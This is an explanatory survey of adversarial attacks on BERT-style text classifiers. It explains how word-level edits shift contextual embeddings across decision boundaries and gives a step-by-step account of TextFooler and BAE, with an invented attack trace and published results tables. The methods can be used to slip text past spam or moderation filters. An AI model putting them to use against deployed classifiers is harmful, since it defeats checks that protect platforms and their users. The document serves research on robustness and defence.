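# Adversarial robustness of contextual embedding models in text classification

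## Contextual embeddings, text classifiers and adversarial inputs

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or legitimate mail, a positive or negative review, or one of four news topics. Many classifiers now use a contextual embedding model, a neural network that turns each word or word fragment into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the whole text around it. BERT, which Google released in 2018, is the best known. These classifiers are accurate on ordinary text, but someone can often make them mislabel a particular text by changing a few characters or words, even though a person would still label it correctly. Spammers did this to much simpler filters in the early 2000s by misspelling telltale words or adding harmless ones. Adversarial robustness is the degree to which a classifier keeps giving correct labels when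 someone alters its input to cause errors.

### From a sentence to a label

*Transformer Teardown* (2024), a code walk-through, traces the short sentence "I love ice cream" through DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. The model had been fine-tuned, or trained further on labelled examples, to distinguish positive sentences from negative ones.

First, a tokenizer splits the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries, and the tokenizer usually splits a word outside it into several fragments. All four words here are in the vocabulary. The tokenizer adds a marker at each end, so the network receives six integers: 101, 1045, 2293, 3256, 6949 and 102.

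Each integer is the index of a row in a lookup table, and each row is a vector of 768 numbers. The program adds a second vector for the token's position and rescales the sum. (BERT itself adds a third, which records whether the token belongs to the first or second of two paired texts.) At this stage the vector for "ice" would be the same in any sentence with "ice" as its third word.

Context enters through self-attention. From every token's vector the network computes three more, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying it with learned matrices. It then compares each token's query with the keys of all the tokens, turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values:

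Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

The rows of Q, K and V are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, d is the length of a key, and softmax exponentiates each number in a list and divides each result by their sum. In a simplified pass with one set of matrices, "ice" puts 98.4% of its weight on the start marker, 1.6% on "cream" and almost none on the other tokens. The real model runs twelve such calculations in parallel, each on 64 numbers, and joins the results. It adds them to the token's earlier vector and passes the sum through a small network that processes each token separately. These steps make up one layer. The base version of BERT has twelve layers, and the last one outputs the contextual embeddings.

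A classifier needs one vector for the whole text, however, and there are six. The usual solution is to keep the first, at the start marker, and drop the others. The marker's input vector is identical in every text, so whatever distinguishes its output from one text to the next has come from the other tokens through attention. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, write this pooled vector as C and put a single linear layer on top of it:

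p = softmax(CWᵀ)

Here W has one row of weights per label. Two labels add 1,536 weights to the 110 million in the encoder (the underlying transformer network), and fine-tuning adjusts all of them together. The classifier assigns "I love ice cream" a probability of 0.9998 for "positive". A softmax over two scores depends only on their difference, which is about 8.6 here. An altered input flips the label if it pushes that difference below zero.

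Earlier systems used static word vectors such as word2vec and GloVe, which give each word one vector regardless of context. "Cold" has the same vector in praise of a cold beer and in a complaint about a cold performance, so the rest of the network has to distinguish the two meanings. Peters, Neumann and colleagues (2018) introduced ELMo in *Deep contextualized word representations*. ELMo uses recurrent networks that read the sentence forwards and backwards, so each token's vector depends on the whole sentence. BERT uses self-attention instead and is trained to predict hidden tokens, which make up 15% of each text. RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's design but improves the training with more data and larger batches. DeBERTa (2020) treats a token's content and position separately in the attention, and DeBERTaV3 is trained to detect which tokens a smaller network has replaced with plausible alternatives.

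*Tougher Text, Smarter Models* (Wang and Lin, 2025) describes the base sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa as the most common baselines in studies of defences. Wang and Lin test versions with 109, 124 and 184 million parameters, respectively. *ModernELECTRA* (Shtopko, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 84.7, 86.4 and 88.1 for the three models on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests.

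### Encoder classifiers in 2026

Large language models can classify text from a written instruction without further training, but people still fine-tune encoders, largely because they cost less to run. Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, compared fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with prompted GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on four standard datasets. The encoders cost between $5 and $33 per million requests, and the language models between $192 and $2,702. On macro F1, a measure of accuracy that gives every label equal weight, the best encoder led by about three points on news topics, tied on short film-review extracts and trailed by less than two points on full-length reviews. The encoders had less of an advantage in speed. On the full-length reviews, the median response time was 345 milliseconds for GPT-4o and 622 milliseconds for RoBERTa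 running on two virtual processors.

Both of those language models are now old. In a newer study, *Do We Still Need Fine-Tuned Classifiers?*, Šuppa and Kopčan (2026) took 24 recent papers and replaced each paper's predictor with Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for every option of a question and needs no training. Jev matched or beat the published method on 12 of 46 test sets, but on only 4 of the 38 where the method had learned from the task's own labels. Training on labels therefore still helps, but an encoder may not be the best model to train. With 500 labelled examples, encoders such as RoBERTa and DeBERTa closed a median 59% of the gap between untrained Jev and the published method, while a 27-billion-parameter language model tuned with LoRA (which trains a small set of added weights) closed 97%. Jev's median price was $0.05 per 1,000 items, or $50 per million. The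 texts differ from Valdes Gonzalez's, so the comparison is rough, but the price advantage of encoders looks much smaller than it did against GPT-4o.

Encoders keep some advantages that have little to do with accuracy. They are small, their weights are open, and an organisation can run a fixed version on its own machines. People still choose them. *WildSEEK* (2026) uses ModernBERT, a newer encoder, to sort users' queries by type, after prompting without training gave unsatisfactory results. The classifier makes 1,000 predictions in 11 seconds. *Mapping CVEs to MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* (2026) treats RoBERTa as the default for labelling records of software vulnerabilities, and found that ModernBERT did no better. Shtopko and colleagues call such encoders the workhorse of production language processing, though their company builds them and so has an interest in the claim. *Koa-decision* (2026)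 also treats fine-tuned encoders as the standard for text classification, even though it argues for adapted generative models.

### What makes an input adversarial

Let F be the target classifier (the encoder with its classification layer), let F(x) be the label it gives to a text x, and let y(x) be the true label, the one a competent reader would give. Suppose that F(x) = y(x). Then x′ is an adversarial example for x if

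F(x′) ≠ F(x),  y(x′) = y(x)  and  x′ ∈ A(x),

where A(x) is the set of altered texts that the attacker may use. An attack is untargeted if any wrong label will do and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. With two labels there is no difference.

A program can check the first condition with a single query. The second requires a human reader, but an attack may try thousands of texts, so researchers build a substitute for the reader into A(x). In *Is BERT Really Robust?*, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) require Sim(x′, x) ≥ ε, where Sim is an automatic measure of the similarity between two texts and ε is a threshold. Outside the formula, they add that people should give both texts the same label, find the same meaning in them and judge the altered one to be natural English. Researchers disagree about how well a similarity score can replace those judgements.

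A(x) is much easier to define for images than for text. It can be the set of all images in which no pixel differs from the original by more than some small ε. People don't notice such a change, so the true label is almost guaranteed to stay the same. Pixel intensities also vary more or less continuously, so an attacker can follow the gradient (the direction in which the classifier's error grows fastest) in small steps.

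Text has no equivalent of a small ε, because the smallest possible change is one character, which a reader can usually see. The size of an edit is also a poor guide to its effect. Replacing "love" in "I love ice cream" with either "adore" or "loathe" changes one word, but only "adore" preserves the label. An attacker can't move gradually from "love" to "adore" either, because almost every point in the continuous space of 768-number vectors corresponds to no token. The attacker therefore has to search a finite but usually enormous set, A(x). If each word of a 20-word sentence has 50 permitted replacements, A(x) has 51²⁰ members, or about 10³⁴.

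### Access and kinds of change

How an attacker searches that set depends on what they can learn about the target model. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's weights and gradients. In a score-based attack, they see only the probabilities the classifier returns, and in a label-only attack (also called hard-label or decision-based), they see only the predicted label. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds the altered text on a substitute model and then uses it on the target, possibly without querying the target beforehand.

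The literature often calls all access except white-box access "black-box", which can mislead. Jin and colleagues' black-box attack is score-based, because the attacker does not know the architecture, parameters or training data but does receive confidence scores. By contrast, someone who posts to a moderated forum learns only whether the post stayed up. Open weights also blur the line between white-box and black-box access. Anyone can download the pre-trained encoder that a company probably used to build its classifier, and this encoder should be a good substitute model for a transfer attack even if the fine-tuned weights are private.

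Attacks also differ in the unit of text they change. Character-level attacks misspell words or use look-alike symbols. Word-level attacks replace whole words. For example, TextFooler, the method of Jin and colleagues, replaces words with near-synonyms. Sentence-level attacks reword the text or insert a phrase. Jin and colleagues object that misspellings and inserted phrases produce unnatural sentences. This matters when the altered text must pass for ordinary prose, but less for spam, whose readers tolerate typing errors.

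### Measures and datasets

Suppose the target classifier correctly labels 920 of 1,000 test texts, giving it a clean accuracy of 92%. The attack skips the 80 texts the classifier already mislabels and tries to alter each of the other 920. Afterwards, the classifier still labels 138 of them correctly.

- Accuracy under attack counts all the texts: 138 / 1,000 = 13.8%.
- The attack success rate counts only those that were right to begin with: (920 − 138) / 920 = 782 / 920 = 85%.

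These invented figures are close to what Jin and colleagues reported for BERT on film reviews. The attack success rate equals 1 − (accuracy under attack / clean accuracy), so it can mislead when read without the clean accuracy. A second classifier with a clean accuracy of 80% and the same 13.8% under attack would show a success rate of about 83%. It would look slightly harder to fool, even though it classifies just as many texts correctly under attack and does worse on ordinary ones. Wang and Lin left generative language models out of their benchmark because the two they tried, Llama3-8B and Phi3-3.8B, had such low clean accuracy that their robustness figures would have meant little.

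Accuracy under attack also depends on the attack and its search budget. The 138 surviving texts may well have adversarial versions that this attack failed to find, so the figure is an upper limit on robustness. Jin and colleagues attacked 1,000 randomly chosen texts per dataset, which gives the 13.8% figure a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Wang and Lin argue for attacking the entire test set. Most papers also report the average number of queries, meaning requests to the target classifier for a prediction. An attack that needs many queries uses more resources and gives the operator more chance to notice it. Jin and colleagues also report the share of words changed. A success rate is hard to interpret without it, because an attacker who may change every word will nearly always succeed.

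Five English datasets recur throughout this research. The sizes below come from Jin and colleagues, except those for SST-2, which are Wang and Lin's.

| Dataset | Texts and labels | Training texts | Test texts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 6,920 | 1,821 | single sentences |
| MR | Sentences from film reviews, positive or negative | 9,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
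| IMDB | Whole film reviews, positive or negative | 25,000 | 25,000 | 215 |
| AG News | News items: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 120,000 | 7,600 | 43 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews, negative (1–2 stars) or positive (4–5 stars) | 560,000 | 38,000 | 152 |

SST-2 exists in two versions. The GLUE version has about 67,000 training examples because it includes labelled phrases from the sentences. Two papers that use SST-2 may therefore have trained their classifiers on quite different amounts of text.

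## How a small edit changes a contextual embedding and the prediction

Replacing one word changes a single vector in the encoder's input. By the last layer, the edit has usually changed the contextual embedding of every token, including the pooled vector at the start marker. The predicted label changes only if the pooled vector moves across the classifier's decision boundary.

### From one token to the pooled vector

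Suppose that someone replaces "love" in "I love ice cream" with "adore", and that "adore" is also a single token. The program looks up a different row of the table for that token. Its position vector stays the same, and so do the input vectors of the other five tokens. (If the new word splits into several fragments, every later token moves to a new position, so its input vector changes too.)

In the first layer, the network computes a new query, key and value for the edited token. The other tokens keep theirs, but their outputs change anyway, because the edited token's value goes into all of them. Let α be the weight that some other token puts on the edited one, v the edited token's old value, and o the other token's old output. A small edit changes the value by Δv and the score between the two tokens (query times key, divided by √d) by Δs. The derivative of self-attention in Castin, Ablin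 and Peyré (2023), *How Smooth Is Attention?*, then reduces to

Δo ≈ α Δv + α Δs (v − o)

The term α Δv passes on the new content of the edited token. The rest of the formula describes how the weights change. If the edited token's score rises, it gains weight and all the others lose some. Everything is multiplied by α, so a slight edit has little effect on a token that puts almost no weight on the edited one. In the earlier simplified pass, for example, "ice" put 1.6% of its weight on "cream" and almost none on "love".

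Replacing a word is not a slight edit, however, and the softmax exponentiates the scores. If a replacement for "cream" scored 4 higher with "ice", it would get about 47% of the weight instead of 1.6%.

The edited token's own output changes for one more reason. Its query is new, so it spreads its weight differently over the whole sentence.

In the first layer, the edit can affect the start marker only through the marker's attention to the edited token. From the second layer on, it can also affect the marker through the vectors of "I", "ice" and "cream", which the edit has already changed. After twelve layers, the change in the pooled vector depends on the entire sentence, so the same replacement can flip the label of one review but not another.

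### A worked example in two dimensions

Real pooled vectors have 768 numbers, but two are enough to show the geometry. Take a classifier with two labels, and let w = (2, −1) be the weights for "positive" minus the weights for "negative". The pooled vector of the original text is c = (0.6, 0.5), so the score is

w · c = 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.5 = 0.7

and the probability of "positive" is 1 / (1 + e^−0.7) = 0.67. An edit shifts the pooled vector by (−0.4, +0.1), to (0.2, 0.6). The score is now 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, the probability is 0.45, and the label has changed to "negative".

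The decision boundary is the line where the score is zero. The distance from the original vector to that line is the score divided by the length of w, or 0.7 / √5 = 0.31. The shift has length 0.41 and moves the vector 0.40 directly towards the boundary, which is enough to cross it. Direction matters as much as length, because a longer shift of (+0.2, +0.4) runs parallel to the boundary and leaves the score at 0.7.

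In 768 dimensions, a shift in a random direction would typically move the embedding towards the boundary by only about 1/28 (1/√768) of the shift's length. But an attacker can search for a more effective edit. A 20-word sentence with 50 permitted replacements per word has 1,000 possible single-word edits, and the attacker can keep the one that lowers the score most, then repeat the search from the edited sentence.

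The last step of such a search may be small. Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, attacked sentences from SST-2 and then restored only the last word that the attack had replaced. This returned the texts to the correct side of the boundary, as expected if the search stops at its first success. They then trained new models on each set of texts. A model trained only on the restored texts classified about 93% of ordinary test sentences correctly, while one trained only on the adversarial texts classified about 15% correctly. Guessing would give about 50%, so the second model had learned a largely reversed pattern. This suggests that the replacements add consistent signals for the wrong label rather than only weakening the signals for the right one.

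The geometry does not explain why a search finds such replacements so easily. To find the reason, researchers have studied the words that classifiers rely on, the rarity of the replacements, the shape of the embedding space and self-attention.

### Reliance on a few cue words

If a classifier bases its decision on a few telltale words, replacing those words removes most of its evidence. In *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, Niven and Kao (2019) measured how well BERT could perform using such cues. Each item in their task has a claim, a reason and two other statements, and the model has to choose the statement that makes the reason support the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The correct statement is that other search engines don't redirect to Google, and the wrong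 one is that they all do.

BERT's best run out of 20 reached 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. Niven and Kao doubted the result because the task seems to need knowledge of the world that nobody had given the model. They found that "not" appeared in exactly one of the two statements in 64% of the items, and that choosing the statement with "not" was right in 61% of those. When they removed the claim and the reason, which left no argument to understand, the best run still reached 71%. They then built a test set that contains every item twice, the second time with the claim negated and the right answer switched, so that each cue favours both answers equally often. BERT's best run fell to 53%, and the median was 50%.

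The rebalanced test is strong evidence that BERT had not learned to follow these arguments, but the evidence about which cues it used is weaker. In the original test set, choosing the answer with "not" was right only 52% of the time, so BERT must have used other words or combinations of words, and Niven and Kao found that it relied on "not" less than simpler models did. The task also had only 1,210 training items, and BERT failed to learn it at all in 5 of the 20 runs. BERT does not always rely on superficial cues, however. Cui, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks*, found that it uses relevant knowledge on commonsense tasks and is more accurate where that knowledge is present.

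The errors also differ, because in the rebalanced test BERT's prediction doesn't change correctly when the right answer changes, whereas in an adversarial example the prediction changes even though the right answer stays the same. "Love" is also good evidence of a positive review. Relying on it would explain why deleting it hurts, but not why replacing it with "adore" would, since "adore" should be just as good a cue.

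### Rare words and word sequences

One difference is that "adore" is less common, so the classifier has had fewer examples to learn from. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Less is More*, tested whether attacks exploit this. They counted how often each n-gram (a sequence of n neighbouring words) occurs in the training data and averaged the counts over a text:

Φₙ(x) = (1 / (L − n + 1)) Σᵢ φ(gᵢ)

Here L is the number of words in the text x, gᵢ is its i-th n-gram, and φ(gᵢ) is the number of times that n-gram occurs in the training data. Six word-replacement attacks targeted BERT and two older kinds of network, using 1,000 texts from IMDB and AG News. The average fell in 91.3% of the adversarial examples for single words, 93.5% for pairs, 87.3% for triples and 72.6% for sequences of four.

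Pairs can reveal what single words hide. In one example, the attack replaces "impressed" with "stunning" in a remark that small children will hardly be impressed by a film. "Stunning" is the more frequent word in the training data, but neither of the pairs that it forms with its new neighbours occurs there at all. (The result is also bad English, which a human reader would notice.)

These percentages are hard to interpret without a baseline. Writers tend to choose common words, so even a random synonym will often be rarer than the original. Lu and colleagues' next experiment partly addresses this. They made two randomly altered versions of each IMDB test text without using an attack, one with lower n-gram frequency and one with higher. Models were less accurate on the lower-frequency texts, but their results on the higher-frequency texts were similar to those on the originals. The detailed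 results they report are for a convolutional network (one that looks at short windows of words), not for BERT.

Lu and colleagues also used frequency in training. Ordinary adversarial training follows the gradient to find the mixtures of synonyms that raise the model's loss, and they replaced the gradient with a rule that favours rare word pairs. Averaged over three attacks and three networks, accuracy under attack on IMDB was 10.7% with standard training, 68.2% with the gradient and 69.3% with the frequency rule. On AG News the figures were 59.1%, 86.1% and 85.5%. Favouring rare pairs therefore seems to expose much the same weaknesses as following the gradient. But both methods use the same sets of synonyms, so some of the gain may come simply from training on synonyms.

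Rarity can't be the whole explanation, because the frequency of word pairs rose in about 4% of the adversarial examples. Lu and colleagues say they do not fully understand why. Low frequency also makes an error more likely without determining which wrong label the classifier will choose.

### Embeddings outside the region of ordinary text

The embeddings of ordinary texts probably occupy a small part of the 768-dimensional embedding space, called a manifold. Training shapes the classifier's behaviour in and around that region. Farther away, its output may be more or less arbitrary, and an unusual combination of words might move an embedding there.

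In *Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, Nguyen and Luu (2022) report that the embeddings of adversarial texts tend to leave the region that ordinary texts' embeddings occupy. To try to move them back, they trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into vectors, to imitate the embeddings of ordinary texts. Because ordinary embeddings form separate clusters, the method first estimates which cluster a new text belongs to. It then generates a batch of vectors from that cluster, picks the one closest to the text's original embedding, and classifies that vector instead.

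Projecting the embedding back into the region tests whether leaving it causes the errors. If it does, the projection should undo them. The table gives results for TextFooler, which could change up to 30% of the words on AG News and 10% on IMDB. The last column is the accuracy gained from projection divided by the accuracy the undefended classifier lost to the attack.

| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, without → with projection | Accuracy under attack, without → with projection | Share of the loss recovered |
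|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, AG News | 94.4% → 94.3% | 27.9% → 50.0% | 33% |
| RoBERTa, AG News | 95.0% → 95.0% | 34.5% → 54.0% | 32% |
| BERT, IMDB | 92.2% → 92.2% | 2.3% → 44.2% | 47% |
| RoBERTa, IMDB | 93.2% → 93.3% | 1.0% → 66.8% | 71% |

Projection barely lowers accuracy on ordinary texts and recovers between a third and nearly three quarters of the accuracy lost to attacks. The remaining loss may consist of errors inside the region. Nguyen and Luu cite work on images which found that adversarial examples of that kind are essentially ordinary mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from randomness. The method draws its candidate vectors at random, so the probabilities it returns fluctuate, and this may keep an attack guided by them from finding a successful edit. Projecting adversarial texts already made against the undefended classifier would separate this effect from that of projection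 itself.

Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting the Layered Intrinsic Dimensionality of Deep Models for Practical Adversarial Training*, examined at which layers adversarial examples leave the region occupied by ordinary texts. For each layer, they found the few directions that account for most of the variation among ordinary texts, then measured how much of an adversarial example's vector those directions fail to capture. In BERT and RoBERTa, the proportion of adversarial examples outside the region grew with depth, whereas in image classifiers and generative models such as LLaMA-2 it was highest in the early layers. The BERT result makes sense because each replacement word has an ordinary input vector and is odd only in combination with its neighbours, which should become apparent as the layers mix the tokens together.

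Changes made later in the network may also do more damage. Slim, Tajeddine and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Defend?*, added worst-case perturbations directly to the vectors of a small three-layer transformer that compresses text, sends it over a noisy channel and reconstructs it. They allowed each number in a vector to change by at most 0.3. The overlap between the reconstructed and original words, on a scale from 0 to 1, was about 0.71 when they perturbed the input embeddings and 0.10 when they perturbed the encoder's output. The size of the loss gradient at each point, measured on unaltered text, predicted this order. But an attacker who can only edit text can't set these vectors freely, and reconstruction is a different task from classification.

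### How far self-attention can amplify a change

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a constant K such that changing the input by some distance never changes the output by more than K times that distance. If the whole classifier had a small K, small changes to the input vectors could not flip a confident prediction. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention has no such constant if its inputs can take any value.

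Their proof is easiest to follow when each token is a single number. Let token i have the value 0. Its score with every other token is then 0, so it puts equal weight on all N tokens and its output is their mean. The derivative of that output with respect to token i is

a · Var(x₁, …, x_N) + 1/N

where a is the product of the query and key weights and Var is the variance of the tokens. Take a = 1 and the tokens 0, 10 and −10. The derivative is 67, so moving the first token from 0 to 0.01 moves its output by about 0.67. With 100 and −100 in place of 10 and −10, the derivative is about 6,667. The further apart the other tokens are, the faster the weights swing from one to another, and nothing in the formula limits how far apart they can be.

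In BERT, something does. Each layer normalises its output vectors, which keeps the inputs to the next layer within some radius R. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) likewise treats the unbounded case as no significant limitation in practice, because the set of possible inputs is finite. For n tokens within radius R, Castin and colleagues proved that

K ≤ √3 ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖² R⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

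where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are the largest factors by which the value matrix and the combined query and key matrix can stretch a vector. So K is finite but can grow with the square root of the text's length. A review from July 2026, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, still describes the limit as one that grows with the length of the text and the size of the input vectors. Kim and colleagues had already warned that a finite constant is of little use if it is very large. Stacking layers makes matters worse, because the worst-case factors multiply: twelve layers that each double a change could enlarge it 4,096 times.

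Castin and colleagues also measured the amplification in a pre-trained BERT on extracts of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland*. It grew roughly with the fourth root of the length, or by a factor of 1.8 between 10 and 100 tokens. In the worst case it would grow by a factor of 3.2, but they found that rate only with vectors constructed to produce it. Their measure adds up the movement at all positions, whereas the classifier uses only the vector at the start marker, so a longer text may have a higher total without that vector moving any more.

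High amplification also means only that a small change in some direction has a large effect, and there may be no synonym in that direction. Kim and colleagues designed a version of self-attention whose amplification has a fixed upper limit for a given text length. This would allow a direct test, but they tried it on language modelling, not against attacks.

If self-attention were the main source of the weakness, networks without it should withstand attacks better. Lu and colleagues attacked three kinds of network after standard training. An LSTM is a recurrent network, which processes text one word at a time. The attacks PWWS and TextFooler replace words greedily in order of importance, while LocalSearch uses more queries to look for the most damaging replacement at each step.

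| Dataset and network | Clean accuracy | Under PWWS | Under TextFooler | Under LocalSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, convolutional | 88.7% | 2.3% | 5.8% | 2.0% |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.4% | 2.4% | 8.2% | 0.9% |
| IMDB, BERT | 94.1% | 34.7% | 36.2% | 3.5% |
| AG News, convolutional | 92.0% | 57.2% | 54.5% | 52.1% |
| AG News, LSTM | 92.8% | 61.4% | 59.2% | 55.3% |
| AG News, BERT | 94.7% | 71.8% | 70.1% | 50.2% |

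BERT did better than the other two in every comparison except LocalSearch on AG News, where it came last. Its 36.2% on IMDB is far above the 2.3% in Nguyen and Luu's test, probably because the two teams allowed different replacements. The older networks have no self-attention and are at least as easy to fool, so self-attention can't be necessary for the weakness. It could still contribute to BERT's weakness, because BERT's extensive pre-training may compensate for a more fragile design.

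## Attacks that replace words

Most published attacks on text classifiers replace whole words. Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, describe every such attack as a combination of four components:

- The goal function tests whether the attack has succeeded. It also scores each altered text, usually as one minus the probability of the correct label, so that the search can tell whether it is getting closer.
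- The transformation produces the candidate set, the replacements that the attack may try for each word.
- The constraints reject altered texts that stray too far from the original, for instance because a replacement has a different part of speech.
- The search decides which words to replace, in what order and with which candidates.

The transformation and the constraints together define the permitted set A(x). A search can try only a tiny fraction of this set. A looser set contains more adversarial examples, so almost any search will succeed more often in it.

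Yoo and colleagues object that papers often introduce a new search method together with a new candidate set or new constraints, so readers can't tell which change raised the success rate. For example, Jin and colleagues compared their attack, TextFooler, with an earlier genetic attack by Alzantot and colleagues, although TextFooler filters texts by sentence similarity and the genetic attack filters them with a language model.

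### TextFooler step by step

TextFooler dates from 2019, and researchers still use it as the standard comparison. It is score-based and has two stages.

In the first stage, the attack deletes each word in turn and asks the classifier for new probabilities. Let p_y(x) be the probability of the correct label y for the text x, and let x∖i be the text without its i-th word. If the predicted label stays the same after the deletion, the importance of the word is

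Iᵢ = p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)

If the deletion changes the predicted label to z, the attack adds the increase in the probability of z:

Iᵢ = [p_y(x) − p_y(x∖i)] + [p_z(x∖i) − p_z(x)]

With two labels, the brackets are equal, so the score doubles. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a deletion that flips the label always lowers p_y further than one that doesn't. With four news topics, the extra term can change the ranking. The attack then removes stop words such as "the" and "but" from the ranking, because replacing them would damage the grammar.

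In the second stage, the attack goes through the remaining words in order of importance and does the following for each:

1. It lists the 50 words whose static vectors have the highest cosine similarity to that of the original word, and keeps those above 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles.) The vectors come from a set designed for finding synonyms. Ordinary word vectors often place "good" close to "bad", since the two occur in similar sentences.
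2. It discards candidates with a different part of speech.
3. It inserts each remaining candidate into the text. A separate network, the Universal Sentence Encoder, turns the texts before and after the change into one vector each, and the attack discards the candidate if their similarity is below a threshold ε.
4. It sends the surviving texts to the target classifier. If any of them gets a wrong label, the attack picks the one most similar to the original and stops. Otherwise it keeps the candidate that lowers p_y the most, provided that one does, and goes on to the next word.

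Jin and colleagues chose the values 50 and 0.7 by trial to balance variety and similarity. The search is greedy, meaning it never undoes a replacement or recalculates the ranking.

### A trace on an invented review

Suppose a classifier correctly labels the review "The service was slow but the soup was delicious" as positive, with a probability of 0.90. The table shows the results of deleting each word, with made-up probabilities. It omits "the" and "was" because deleting them makes almost no difference.

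| Deleted word | Probability of "positive" | Importance |
|---|---|---|
| delicious | 0.30 | 0.60 + 0.60 = 1.20 |
| but | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| soup | 0.86 | 0.04 |
| service | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| slow | 0.96 | −0.06 |

"But" would come second, but it is a stop word. The attack therefore starts with "delicious" and continues with "soup".

Suppose the nearest neighbours of "delicious" are "tasty", "delectable", "scrumptious", "juicy" and "deliciously". The part-of-speech filter removes "deliciously", and the sentence filter removes "juicy". The classifier gives probabilities of 0.81 for "tasty", 0.66 for "delectable" and 0.58 for "scrumptious". All three are still above 0.5, so the attack keeps "scrumptious", the most damaging.

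For "soup", the surviving candidates are "stew" (0.55), "broth" (0.47) and "chowder" (0.44). The last two flip the label, so the attack chooses between them by similarity. It picks "broth", even though "chowder" lowers the probability further. The result is "The service was slow but the broth was scrumptious", which the classifier labels negative. The attack has changed two of nine words (22%) and used 16 queries: one for the original, nine for the deletions and six for the candidates.

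The released TextFooler program differs from this description. According to code comments in TextAttack, an open-source library that reimplements published attacks, the program used a word-similarity threshold of 0.5, not 0.7, so its word filter was looser than the paper states. The program also did not divide the angle between the two sentence vectors by π when calculating sentence similarity. This error made the sentence filter much stricter than its nominal threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the correct formula accepts angles up to 90 degrees, but the faulty one accepts only angles up to about 29 degrees.

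TextAttack's version compares windows of 15 words and skips the sentence check for shorter texts, such as the nine-word review. Like Jin and colleagues' pseudocode, it compares each new text with the previous version rather than the original, so small shifts in meaning can add up over several replacements.

### Results on BERT and older networks

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on four of the datasets described earlier and on a fifth dataset of news articles, averaging 885 words, that the classifier must label as real or fake.

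| Dataset | BERT, clean accuracy | BERT, under attack | Words changed | Queries per text | Convolutional network, under attack | Recurrent network, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| IMDB | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| AG News | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| MR | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 | 2.8% | 3.1% |
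| Fake news | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 | 15.9% | 16.4% |

The older networks ended up less accurate than BERT on every dataset. The number of queries grew roughly in proportion to text length, at five to eight per word. On the fake-news task, the attack easily made real articles look fake but had much more difficulty making fake articles look real, so the 19.3% is an average of two very different cases.

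These figures are for BERT after ordinary fine-tuning in 2019, and newer training methods leave classifiers considerably more accurate under the same attack. Gidatkar, Ajao and Shardlow (2025) ran TextFooler on BERT again in *Differential Robustness in Transformer Language Models*, and accuracy on 100 film-review sentences fell from 48% to 3%. Their result is little evidence about a properly trained classifier, because guessing between the two labels would give about 50%.

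Jin and colleagues also tested what the ranking contributes. When the attack picked words at random but changed the same share of them, BERT kept an accuracy of 68.3% on MR and 80.8% on AG News, compared with 11.5% and 12.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues found a much smaller effect. In five of their six tests on BERT and customer or film reviews, a random order achieved a success rate within five percentage points of the ranking by deletion. (In the sixth, it achieved 72.3% against 91.9%.)

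The two experiments measure different things. Yoo and colleagues' random search could keep replacing words until it succeeded or had tried them all, so a poor order mostly led to extra edits. On Yelp, with replacements drawn from word vectors, it changed 8.2% of the words, while the search that used the ranking changed 6.9%. The ranking therefore matters most when an attacker can change only a few words.

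Removing the sentence filter made less difference. Accuracy under attack fell from 11.5% to 6.2% on MR and from 13.6% to 11.2% on IMDB. Average similarity to the original fell from 0.65 to 0.58 on MR and from 0.86 to 0.82 on IMDB.

### Replacements from a masked language model

TextFooler finds candidate replacements using static word vectors, which do not depend on the rest of the sentence. For "poor" in "The restaurant service was poor", the candidates may include "broke", a synonym in a different sense. Jin and colleagues report a similar error, in which "testify" replaces "shows" in a sentence about a man showing ransom money to another.

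BERT is pre-trained to predict hidden tokens from their context, so an attacker can use a copy of it to propose replacement words that fit the sentence. Three teams published attacks of this kind in 2020.

*BAE* (Garg and Ramakrishnan, 2020) ranks words by the effect of deleting them, as TextFooler does. It then replaces each word with a mask token and takes BERT's 50 most probable predictions as candidate replacements. Given the sentence "This film offers many delights and surprises", TextFooler produced "This flick citations disparate revel and surprises", while BAE, using replacement alone, produced "This movie offers enough delights and surprises". TextAttack's version of TextFooler's part-of-speech filter lets nouns and verbs replace each other, which would explain how "offers" became "citations".

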